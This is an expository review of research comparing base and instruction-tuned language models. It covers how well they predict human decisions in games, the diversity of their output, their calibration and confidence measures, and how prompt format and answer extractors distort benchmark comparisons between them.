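The largest losses in a recent comparison of base and tuned models were in predicting human behaviour. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart) tested 120 matched pairs from 23 model families on 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games.

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product to a buyer over 20 rounds, and the buyer decides whether to believe the description. In the negotiation game, the players negotiate the price of a single item. The last group contains ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect, and the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.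 The people played against language models, though nobody told them for certain that their opponents were models.

Each model read the rules and the game so far, up to the point where the person chose. The researchers took the probabilities it gave to the possible decisions and divided the probability of accepting by their total. They then correlated these predictions with what people did. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation won:

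| Game | Human decisions | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| All | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

The researchers counted 235 of the 480 possible comparisons. They excluded a pair of models from a game if either model gave the allowed decisions less than 80% of its probability, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Base models also won most comparisons with every other threshold the researchers tried.

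In the main comparison, base models were prompted in plain text and tuned models in their own chat templates, and base models won by 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both were prompted in plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both were prompted in the chat template. Format may therefore explain part of the lead, but base models won even in a format they had not been trained to use. Changing the prompt's wording made little difference. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do.

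Unlike on Anthropic's benchmarks, the loss was no smaller in larger models. In bargaining, the median gap between the two correlations was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

Tuned models did better when there was no history to follow. On 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, tuned models won 57 of 71 comparisons, and most of those in each of the 12 types of game. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, they won 62 of 90. They also led in the first round of the repeated games. In bargaining, for example, they led by 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models led by 82 to 4 from the second round onward.

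### Do tuned models predict how people should behave?

Shapira and colleagues explain these results by a normative bias. Tuning rewards replies that human raters approve of, so a tuned model predicts that people will behave as they should. Such a model would predict well where people play textbook strategies and badly where they bluff, retaliate or hold a grudge. As evidence, they compared predictions for the one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The tuned models' predictions correlated at 0.41 on average and the base models' at 0.28.

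The tuned models' wins rule out the possibility that tuning damaged the models in general. They also suggest that poor calibration isn't the whole explanation. Overconfident probabilities could lower the correlation in the repeated games, but they should have lowered it in the one-shot games too.

Tuned models may instead lose their lead after the first round because tuning made them worse at picking up patterns from a transcript. People have a reason to retaliate after that round, but the model also has a longer record to read, so the timing fits both explanations. In the persuasion results, base models led by 14.5 to 1 when the seller knew the product's quality, but by only 2.3 to 1 when the seller did not. This fits the transcript explanation, because a seller who knows the quality can build up a record of honesty or lying, which leaves more to learn from the history.

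The word "normative" also covers two different standards. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to defect. Human raters would presumably prefer cooperation. The theory uses the first standard to explain why tuned models win one-shot games and the second to explain why they lose repeated ones. Both explanations could be true, but a bias that can favor either defection or cooperation is hard to refute. A sharper test would use only the later rounds and compare decisions where people followed the norm with those where they broke it. The tuned models' errors should be concentrated in the second group if the theory is right, but appear in both if the models are worse at using history.

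The researchers describe the change as one in the behaviour the model expresses, with its underlying knowledge intact. The one-shot results support this for knowledge of games in general. The evidence is weaker for repeated games, because none of the prompts restored the tuned models' performance. If the cause is a changed default, a one-sentence instruction does not reverse it. Base models still led by 100 to 6 when the models were told to play a selfish person, and by 102 to 4 when told to play an emotional person.

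### Less variety and a common style

Shapira and colleagues link their result to the narrower range of text that models write after tuning. They cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback significantly reduces the diversity of outputs.

The training objective itself predicts some narrowing. If training maximises reward minus β times the drift from a starting model π_0, the best possible policy is

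π*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_0(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β).

If the starting model is equally likely to tell either of two jokes and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, then with OpenAI's usual β of 0.02, the odds in favour of that joke become e^5, about 148 to 1. A slight preference among raters would almost eliminate the other joke. Real training stops short of this optimum, so the actual effect is smaller but in the same direction. The model can still tell the second joke, so the loss is a change in default, but a user would rarely see that joke.

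Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, measured how far models drift from human style. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of a wide range of British English texts and compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next. The comparison used 67 features of vocabulary and grammar, which linguists combine into six dimensions, such as how narrative a text is. The researchers divided each model's average shift by a measure of how much the two halves of the human texts differed.

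The Llama 3.1 405B base model came closest to human style, with a shift about as large as the ordinary difference between two halves of a human text. The instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of those texts had nearly the same values on two dimensions. Most models also made references more explicit than the human authors did, but davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, matched people well on this dimension.

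The comparison was not quite equal because only the tuned models needed instructions. They tended to answer questions in the text or summarise it, so the researchers had to tell them to continue in the same style for at least 5,000 words. The main score is also an average shift away from human style, so it does not directly measure how varied a model's texts are. The bunching in the tuned Llama's output is better evidence of lost variety.

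The advantage of base models did not extend to Czech. Neither davinci-002 nor either version of Llama produced usable Czech text. A tuned Claude model scored best, but its Czech was still about as far from human style as the worst models' English.

Milička and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo both with a short request to continue the text and with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023. The long prompt changed the style substantially and fairly evenly across genres. In English, the output with the long prompt was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to that of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the short request. The weights were the same both times, so this part of the assistant style is a default that the prompt can change. Sampling temperature had no systematic effect, so a user who wants a different style has to change the prompt or the model.

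## Calibration before and after tuning

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Base models come close to this on multiple-choice tests and short factual questions, while tuned models are usually overconfident. When tuning narrows a model's output to fewer replies, it raises the probabilities of those replies, which may then no longer match how often they are correct. Accuracy often rises at the same time, so a user may get more right answers, but the model's confidence may be a worse guide to which answers are wrong.

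### Expected calibration error

The usual measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (|*B_m*|/*N*) × |acc(*B_m*) − conf(*B_m*)|.

Here *N* is the total number of answers, |*B_m*| is the number in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. An invented test of 100 questions, with three bins, works like this:

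| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum of the last column, 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Most of it comes from the answers the model was most confident in.

A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. The model in the table got 65 answers right, and a model that reported 65% confidence every time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not show which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out this weakness and notes that ECE also changes with the choice of bins. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0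 for wrong), avoids the first problem. Lower scores are better, and the model in the table scores about 0.21, while the one that always reports 65% scores about 0.23. Some studies score only the answer a model chose and others score every option, so ECE values are best compared within a study.

### Why next-token training favours honest probabilities

Suppose a certain kind of question has two possible answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. A model that gives the first answer probability *q* receives an average pretraining penalty of

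−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*).

If a model assigns probability *q* to an answer that is correct 60% of the time, its expected log loss is 0.696 nats at *q* = 0.7 and 1.85 at *q* = 0.99. The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when *q* = 0.6, the true frequency.

Reinforcement learning has a different optimum. Suppose one answer is right 60% of the time and the only alternative is right the other 40%, and the model gives the first answer with probability *q*. If a reply earns 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the average reward is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*. This rises until *q* = 1, so training pushes the model towards complete confidence in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model restrains this push, but neither it nor direct preference optimization rewards the model for matching the true frequency.

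This arithmetic covers one-token answers, such as a letter. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the argument to open-ended questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They drew 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of replies in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is right.

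Nakkiran and colleagues' theory has three steps. First, they prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when a certain kind of adjustment to its answer probabilities would not reduce the pretraining loss. For example, if a model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every phrasing of that answer would reduce the loss. Second, they assume that pretraining finds all such adjustments that are easy to learn. Third, they argue that an adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own final answers from the question alone, because it has to start adjusting at the first token. They fully prove only the first step and have partial results for the other two.

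More than 650 experiments, on models of up to 72 billion parameters, mostly supported the theory. Base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version trained with direct preference optimization was much worse calibrated than the base model or the version with supervised fine-tuning alone.

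### Base models that reason before answering

The exception was mathematics with written reasoning. Base models were calibrated on math problems when they answered immediately, but became underconfident when they reasoned first. This is consistent with the theory, because a model usually cannot predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 base models to predict the spread of the model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

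The underconfidence depends partly on how the study defines a correct answer. Suppose 30 of 50 replies reach the right result and the other 20 contain various errors. The model's confidence is 60%, but its most common answer is right. If this happens on most problems, the measured accuracy is close to 100%. For a user who reads only one reply, 60% would be about right. The result is still a reason not to treat good calibration as a fixed property of base models.

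### Anthropic's models and GPT-4

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) provided the first detailed evidence on large models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt showed lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples. Calibration was much worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the 52B model chose too rarely.

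In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested models that Anthropic had trained on human preferences. These looked very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. At that setting, a 90–10 split between two options becomes 71–29, and a 99–1 split becomes 86–14. This adjustment, called temperature scaling, leaves accuracy unchanged because the more probable option stays the same. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

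OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, before and after post-training. The base model's confidence in an option generally matched how often that option was right, but OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". GPT-4's average exam score barely changed with tuning, so a model can lose calibration without becoming less accurate.

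Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most recent evidence therefore comes from models with downloadable weights.

### Six pairs on MMLU

A tuned model's overconfidence might come from its training or from the chat template researchers usually test it with. To separate the two, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six matched pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU. They gave both models in each pair the same plain-text prompt, then ran the tuned model again with its chat template. They used the probabilities of the letters A to D to compute expected calibration error (ECE) over all four options, with ten bins.

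| Model | Base accuracy (%) | Tuned accuracy, plain text (%) | Base ECE (points) | Tuned ECE, plain text (points) | Tuned ECE, chat template (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 68.8 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 78.6 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 57.0 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
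| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.4 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

With the prompt held fixed, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The Brier score also got worse in every pair, even though accuracy rose, so the result does not depend on how ECE is calculated.

Tuning raised ECE in every model, from 2 points in the larger Llama model to 32 in the smaller Gemma model, with a median increase of just under 10. In each family, ECE rose more in the smaller model. The template's share of the increase is less certain than the training's, because the chat prompt had slightly different wording as well as role labels.

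In all six pairs, the tuned model had a higher calibration error in its familiar format than in plain text. The unfamiliarity of plain text therefore cannot explain the calibration gap between the base and tuned models.

### Judging an answer as its own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that tuned models are especially confident in answers presented as their own. They showed each tuned model a question with one of the four options as the proposed answer, either in the assistant's message or in the user's, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They measured the model's confidence by the probability of the word "true", a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

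Models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own, by an average of 16 points on the first measure, 18 on the second and 27 on the third. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. The effect also appeared in mathematics problems and open-ended questions, and in GPT-5.2, where ECE was 8 to 11 points higher. A tendency to flatter the user would have had the opposite effect.

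Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it would have given only if confident. That inference would be reasonable in ordinary use, but it fails here because the researchers inserted the answers, and three quarters of them were wrong. Differences in prompt wording could also explain some of the effect, since the percentage prompt, for example, asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

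The finding suggests an easy fix. Putting the model's answer into a new user message before asking for its confidence reduced overconfidence without retraining.

### Why tuned models become overconfident

One proposed cause of overconfidence is that reward models favour confident replies whether or not they are correct, so reinforcement learning teaches the language model to sound sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model built by the OpenAssistant project penalised hedging heavily, but it also preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. Average scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Raising the temperature did not stop language models from choosing emphatic phrases over hedged ones, so overconfident wording is a separate problem from overconfident probabilities.

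*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) offers another explanation, preference collapse, in which training concentrates probability on the preferred answer and neglects alternatives that might be right. In theory, even a slightly higher reward can make one reply almost certain, as in the earlier example of the two jokes, so training can produce overconfidence without rewarding confident wording.

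Under both explanations, training on preferences or rewards harms calibration. The effect of supervised fine-tuning is less clear. It uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should favour well-calibrated probabilities. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports this, reporting that supervised fine-tuning cut the ECE of Qwen3-4B from 16.3 points to 3.4, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization produced overconfidence. But *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 2 models saved after each stage of tuning and found that every stage, including the supervised one, hurt calibration on trivia questions.

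These results may be compatible. The loss rewards accurate probabilities only for text like the training data. Fine-tuning on questions like those in the test should therefore improve calibration, while fine-tuning on polished replies to general requests, nearly all of them correct, may teach the model to give any answer confidently. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

For models that reason, it also matters when researchers measure confidence. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning gave the best signal for deciding when to stop reasoning. The most useful confidence before reasoning came from on-policy distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs with guidance from a stronger model.

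### Confidence stated in words

In 2023, asking tuned models to state their confidence seemed to be a simple way around the problem. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five tuned models how likely their answers were to be right, and compared the stated probabilities with the models' own, estimated from how often each answer came up in ten samples. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's expected calibration error was 14.0 points from sampling and 6.8 from stated percentages. On SciQ, a set of science questions, stating a percentage for a single guess only lowered the error from 25.6 to 23.4, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 6.5.

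The gains were uneven. Claude 1 did worse on SciQ when it stated a percentage for one guess. Llama 2 70B Chat had lower calibration error with stated percentages, but those percentages were a poorer guide to which answers were right.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got very different results. Their tuned models, in the chat template, had an average ECE of 22 points using letter probabilities, 61 using stated percentages, and 50 using verbal ratings. Base models had lower errors for both stated percentages (39 points) and verbal ratings (34 points).

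Much of this conflict comes from which answers the models judged. Tian and colleagues asked about answers the model had chosen, which were often right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option in turn, and only one in four was right, so a model that said 85% each time would have an ECE of 60 points. Averaged over the six models, confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. The total should be 100%, so the models were inconsistent, but judging every option is a harsher test than judging only the chosen answer. Asking for several guesses at once probably improved ChatGPT's calibration because it had to weigh the alternatives against each other.

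In a comparison closer to ordinary use, Tan and colleagues tested three tuned models on five sets of questions. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the same model's token probabilities in 13 of 15 cases, so Tian and colleagues' main finding still holds for many newer models. That finding does not show that tuned models are as well calibrated as base models, because it concerns only stated confidence and token probabilities from the same tuned model.

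One study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), does find that tuned Qwen3 models are better calibrated than the base versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The tuned models had lower ECE whether confidence came from token probabilities, stated numbers or hedging in the text. But tuning had raised the ECE of Qwen3 4B by 20 points on the original MMLU.

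The two studies tested base models under very different conditions. Tao and colleagues asked models to reason briefly before answering, a condition in which Nakkiran and colleagues found base models poorly calibrated. Tao and colleagues' token measure also averages over the whole response, so it reflects how predictable the wording of the reasoning was as well as how likely the answer was to be right. They excluded replies in the wrong format, which base models probably produced more often. Base models' calibration advantage is therefore well supported for direct answers, but it may disappear when a model has to reason and report its confidence in a set format.

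### Using the base model as a reference

Temperature scaling needs questions with known answers, because a developer chooses the temperature that makes confidence match accuracy. One temperature may also suit some tokens better than others. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. They report 10% to 50% better calibration than earlier methods on three benchmarks.

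If the base model is well calibrated, it can take the place of the known answers. Tan and colleagues let the tuned model write an answer *y* to a question *x*, then gave both to its base model and averaged the probabilities of the answer's *T* tokens:

*c*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*T*) Σ *p*_base(*y_t* | *x*, *y_1*, …, *y_(t−1)*).

The user still gets the tuned model's answer, with the base model's confidence attached. Running two models is expensive, so they also trained a linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's. With this map, the system needs only the base model's small output layer. Averages over their 15 combinations of model and dataset show how the methods compare:

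| Source of confidence | Average ECE (points) |
|---|---|
| Tuned model's token probabilities | 37.0 |
| Tuned model's stated confidence | 28.7 |
| Linear map to the base model's state | 18.6 |
| Base model's token probabilities | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling with known answers | 8.7 |

Using the base model as a reference cut the error by more than half without known answers, though using known answers reduced it further. The base model is an imperfect reference because its confidence was still off by 20 to 30 points on the harder factual questions.

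Other methods use the base model only to choose a temperature for the tuned model. They pick the value of τ that minimises

D_KL(*p*_base ‖ softmax(*z*/τ)),

where *z* lists the tuned model's raw scores for the options. This works well when the two models prefer the same answer. Suppose instead that the base model favours A by 60% to 40% and the tuned model favours B by 95% to 5%. No temperature can reverse the tuned model's order, so the closest match is an even split, which needs an infinite temperature. Too many such cases would make the tuned model underconfident everywhere.

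*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median pair of base and tuned models disagreed on 29% of medical questions and 47% of mathematics problems. Excluding these disagreements gave an average expected calibration error of 6.7 points on the medical questions. Keeping them, but giving more weight to those where the tuned model's answer was plausible according to the base model and other pretrained models, reduced the error to 5.1 points.

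### Is overconfidence a loss of knowledge?

All six models became more accurate on MMLU after tuning, but they could still have lost information about which of their answers were doubtful. The success of temperature scaling suggests that they kept much of this information, because a single temperature cannot contain facts about individual questions. Low ECE alone doesn't prove this, since a temperature that made every answer equally confident could also bring ECE close to zero.

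Brier scores are a better test, and Tan and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B differ by benchmark. On TriviaQA, temperature scaling lowered the tuned model's Brier score from 0.209 to 0.170, about the same as the 0.172 from the base model's probabilities. On MMLU, the two methods had similar ECE, but the Brier score was 0.202 with temperature scaling and 0.147 with the base model's probabilities. Both methods rated the same answers, so the base model's probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the tuned model's did.

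The linear map suggests that the tuned model still had this information on MMLU. Its only input is the tuned model's internal state, and its Brier score was 0.150, almost as good as the base model's. The map was trained on the base model's states, but Tan and colleagues report that it also works on new questions, so it is unlikely to have just memorized the answers. Tuning seems to have changed how the model turned its internal state into probabilities more than it removed information about uncertainty from that state.

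Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, reached a similar view by comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B layer by layer. When both chose the same answer, their predictions stayed close through the layers, and the tuned model mainly ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, their predictions split sharply at a middle layer. Overconfidence looks like a change of scale when the answers agree, while disagreement involves a change in how the model reaches its answer.

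*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports that modest extra fine-tuning can repair an overconfident model. Calibration may be harder to restore in a model trained further for better performance, which enters what the paper calls a "non-calibratable" regime. For such models, the researchers add a penalty for calibration error to the fine-tuning loss.

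## Experiments that change the prompt format or the scoring

Munjal and colleagues' mathematics scores showed that a new grader can remove most of the gap between a base model and its tuned version. Five common faults in a test can make a base model look weaker than it is, and each has a counterpart that does the same to a tuned model:

| Fault | Effect on a base model | Effect on a tuned model |
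|---|---|---|
| Prompt of an unfamiliar kind | Continues a bare instruction instead of carrying it out | Answers or summarises a text that it should continue |
| Wrong chat template | Rambles or writes nonsense after markers it never saw in training | Has to work without the markers it was trained on |
| Answer in the wrong place | States the answer in a sentence when the extractor reads only boxes | Boxes the answer when the extractor reads only a line beginning "Answer:" |
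| Text that runs on | Adds a new question, whose answer the extractor picks up | Reaches the length limit before it gives an answer |
| Letters in place of answer text | Has not learned to match letters to options | Can lose points on sentence completion, where letters suit the task badly |

Some of these faults make a score meaningless. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the Qwen3-1.7B base model produced gibberish when given the chat template. RL-trained models can also run on. Lyu found that Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and the RL-trained versions of both, none of which has a chat template, reached the 2,048-token limit on 61% to 86% of questions.

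### Answer letters or answer text

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) measured how much scores depend on whether the model chooses a letter or the program scores the text of each answer, in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models. They ran 15 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, with five worked examples in every prompt. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored about chance when choosing a letter, but above chance when the program scored the answer text.

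For strong models, the order was reversed. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with answer text. Text scoring lowers a strong model's score because the prompt doesn't list the options together. The model can't choose by elimination, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense on its own.

Models learn to answer with option letters during pretraining. On MMLU, OLMo-7B-0424 scored near chance with letters until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its letter score then overtook its text score. Letter scores alone would have made the model's knowledge appear to jump suddenly, although its text score was already rising.

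Some published results score the answer text and others score the answer letter. On a public leaderboard that scored the text, Llama 2 13B got 59.4% on ARC-Challenge and Llama 3 8B got 60.2%. Meta scored the letter and reported 67.6% and 78.6% for the same models. Both evaluations put 25 examples in the prompt, but the gap between the models was 0.8 points on the leaderboard and 11 points in Meta's results.

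The OLMES rule is to run each model both ways and keep the higher score, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows it. Keeping the higher of two scores raises every model's result by chance, but only slightly with a thousand questions. In a matched pair, both models need the same two attempts. OLMES covers only base models, so it doesn't specify how to divide a prompt into messages for a tuned model.

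The better method also depends on the task. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with no examples in the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with text. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with text. Adding worked examples to the prompt narrowed such gaps, but the worse method often still scored lower even with ten examples.

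Gu and colleagues found no such deficit for strong models, whose letter scores on HellaSwag matched or exceeded their text scores. The prompts may explain the difference. Gu and colleagues included five examples and an instruction to choose the best continuation. Lee and colleagues gave the unfinished passage, the lettered options and the word "Completion:", so a model could easily have missed that it should answer with a letter. That prompt probably caused some of the 36-point gap.

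### Prompts built for base models

*BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines several remedies into one method. For questions that need a written answer, the prompt gives almost no instructions. It shows solved problems, each starting with "Problem:" and ending with a boxed answer, followed by the new problem. Generation stops if the model writes "Problem:" again, so an invented second question can't spoil the first answer. For multiple choice, the method leaves out the list of options and compares whole statements, such as "The capital of China is Beijing" and the same sentence with Shanghai.

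The researchers saved 1B and 2B models at many points in pretraining, 96 in all, and checked whether the scores rose as training went on. Their measure was Kendall's rank correlation,

τ = 4*P*/(*n*(*n* − 1)) − 1,

where *n* is the number of saved models and *P* is the number of pairs in which the model with more training also scored higher. If that holds for every pair, τ is 1, and if it holds for half of them, τ is 0. For the 1B model on MMLU-Pro, τ rose from 0.382 with the original method to 0.778 with BOSE. In other words, the model with more training came out ahead in 89% of pairs instead of 69%.

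Across nine benchmarks, the average τ rose from 0.423 to 0.552 for the 1B model and from 0.566 to 0.648 for the 2B model. The 2B model improved less on all three multiple-choice benchmarks, and on one of them τ fell slightly. That fits the OLMES finding that models have less trouble answering with letters as they improve. BOSE also made results less stable on Minerva Math at both sizes, perhaps because the problems were too hard for such small models.

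A stable score helps a developer choose between training recipes, but it can rise steadily and still be far below what the model can do. Luan and colleagues also fine-tuned 24 of the saved models on identical data. They report that BOSE brought the ranking of base models closer to the ranking of the tuned ones, and this claim matters more than score stability for comparisons with tuned models.

### Training ten vectors to teach the format

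Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, replaced the written prompt with one found by training. A language model converts each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The researchers place ten extra vectors, *S*, in front of the question's own, so that the model's input is

*Z* = [*S*; *E*(*X*)],

where *E*(*X*) stands for the vectors of the question *X*. They train only *S*, on about 640 examples from the benchmark's training set, and leave the model's weights alone. The training takes 80 steps, or about a minute and a half for a 7B model. The ten vectors hold 0.0006% as many numbers as the model has weights, which leaves little room for new facts.

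Erkan, in a blog post with the same title, gives an example from GSM8K. Mimi picks up two dozen seashells, Kyle finds twice as many, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. The answer has to come after four hash signs. A base model correctly worked out that Leigh had 16 shells but left out the hash signs. It then repeated the question, answered 8, and kept generating text. With the trained vectors in front of the input, it did the same arithmetic, wrote the hash signs and 16, and stopped.

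To test whether the vectors improved anything besides format, the researchers measured format accuracy, the share of responses in the expected form whether right or wrong, and knowledge accuracy, the share that are correct in any form. During training, format accuracy rose to 90–100%, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. Before training, base models scored near zero on most datasets when the grader required an exact match, even with three examples in the prompt. After training, their scores were comparable to those of tuned models.

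The flat line for knowledge accuracy is good evidence for multiple-choice questions, where the program compared the probabilities of the options. It is weaker evidence for open questions, because there another language model checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the response. The rambling answer about seashells would have passed that check. If the vectors taught the model to settle on 16 instead of going on to 8, knowledge accuracy would not have changed, even though the model would have learned more than where to put hash signs.

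The researchers also tested whether a base model's score predicts how good its tuned version will be. They counted the swaps between neighbours needed to turn the ranking of the seven base models into the ranking of their tuned versions. One base ranking made with ordinary prompts needed about 11 swaps. Two random rankings of seven models differ by 10.5 swaps on average, so scores from ordinary prompts may have predicted nothing. Base rankings made with trained vectors were closer to the tuned ranking. Some tuned models also scored higher with the vectors, so a fair comparison between a base model and its tuned version would use them for both.

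### The same outputs read by different extractors

Lyu's *Same Answer, New Box* isolates the scoring completely, because the models' outputs never change. Lyu stored the answers of base models and the RL-trained models made from them, then scored them with extractors copied from public code and with one fixed extractor of his own. If acc(*M*, *e*) is the accuracy of model *M* according to extractor *e*, then

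reported gain = acc(RL, *h*) − acc(base, *h*)

fixed gain = acc(RL, ω) − acc(base, ω)

format share = (reported gain − fixed gain)/reported gain,

where *h* is a public extractor and ω is the fixed one. The fixed extractor accepts a letter in a box, after "the answer is", on a line by itself and in a few similar places. If it finds no answer, it counts the question as wrong.

For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, the reported gain is 30.6 points and the fixed gain is 9.8 points, so the format share is (30.6 − 9.8)/30.6, or 68%.

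The full experiment had seven model pairs, eight benchmarks and two prompts, one of which asked for a boxed letter. Lyu's main result concerns MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which are outside the mathematics that the reinforcement learning rewarded. Four pairs, all with 7B models, showed a clear gain on these benchmarks that could be measured with the fixed extractor. Across 46 combinations of pair, benchmark, prompt and extractor, the average gain was 22.5 points as reported and 4.0 points with a fixed extractor. The format share, which is the fraction of the reported gain that disappeared with a fixed extractor, was 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%).

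This happened because the base models boxed their answers less often. They did so in 27% of the answers that the fixed extractor could read, compared with 58% for the RL-trained models. Asking for a box reduced the format share only from 86% to 79%, because the base models often still didn't produce one.

Because Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, it needed an independent check. No person has read the responses, but two other language models read 2,720 of them without being shown which model had written each one or what the right answer was, and a third resolved disagreements. Their readings give a format share of 77%, with an interval from 70% to 85%.

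The ARC-Challenge example shows how much depends on the extractor. All four gains come from the same 1,000 outputs:

| Extractor | Measured gain from reinforcement learning (points) |
|---|---|
| Reads only boxes | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's, which reads boxes and then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals', which reads only a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

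Even a difference of 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs, compared with 7 of the RL-trained model's. This was often because the base model had written out an option in full. The independent readers checked 80 questions from this set and found both models right on 90% of them.

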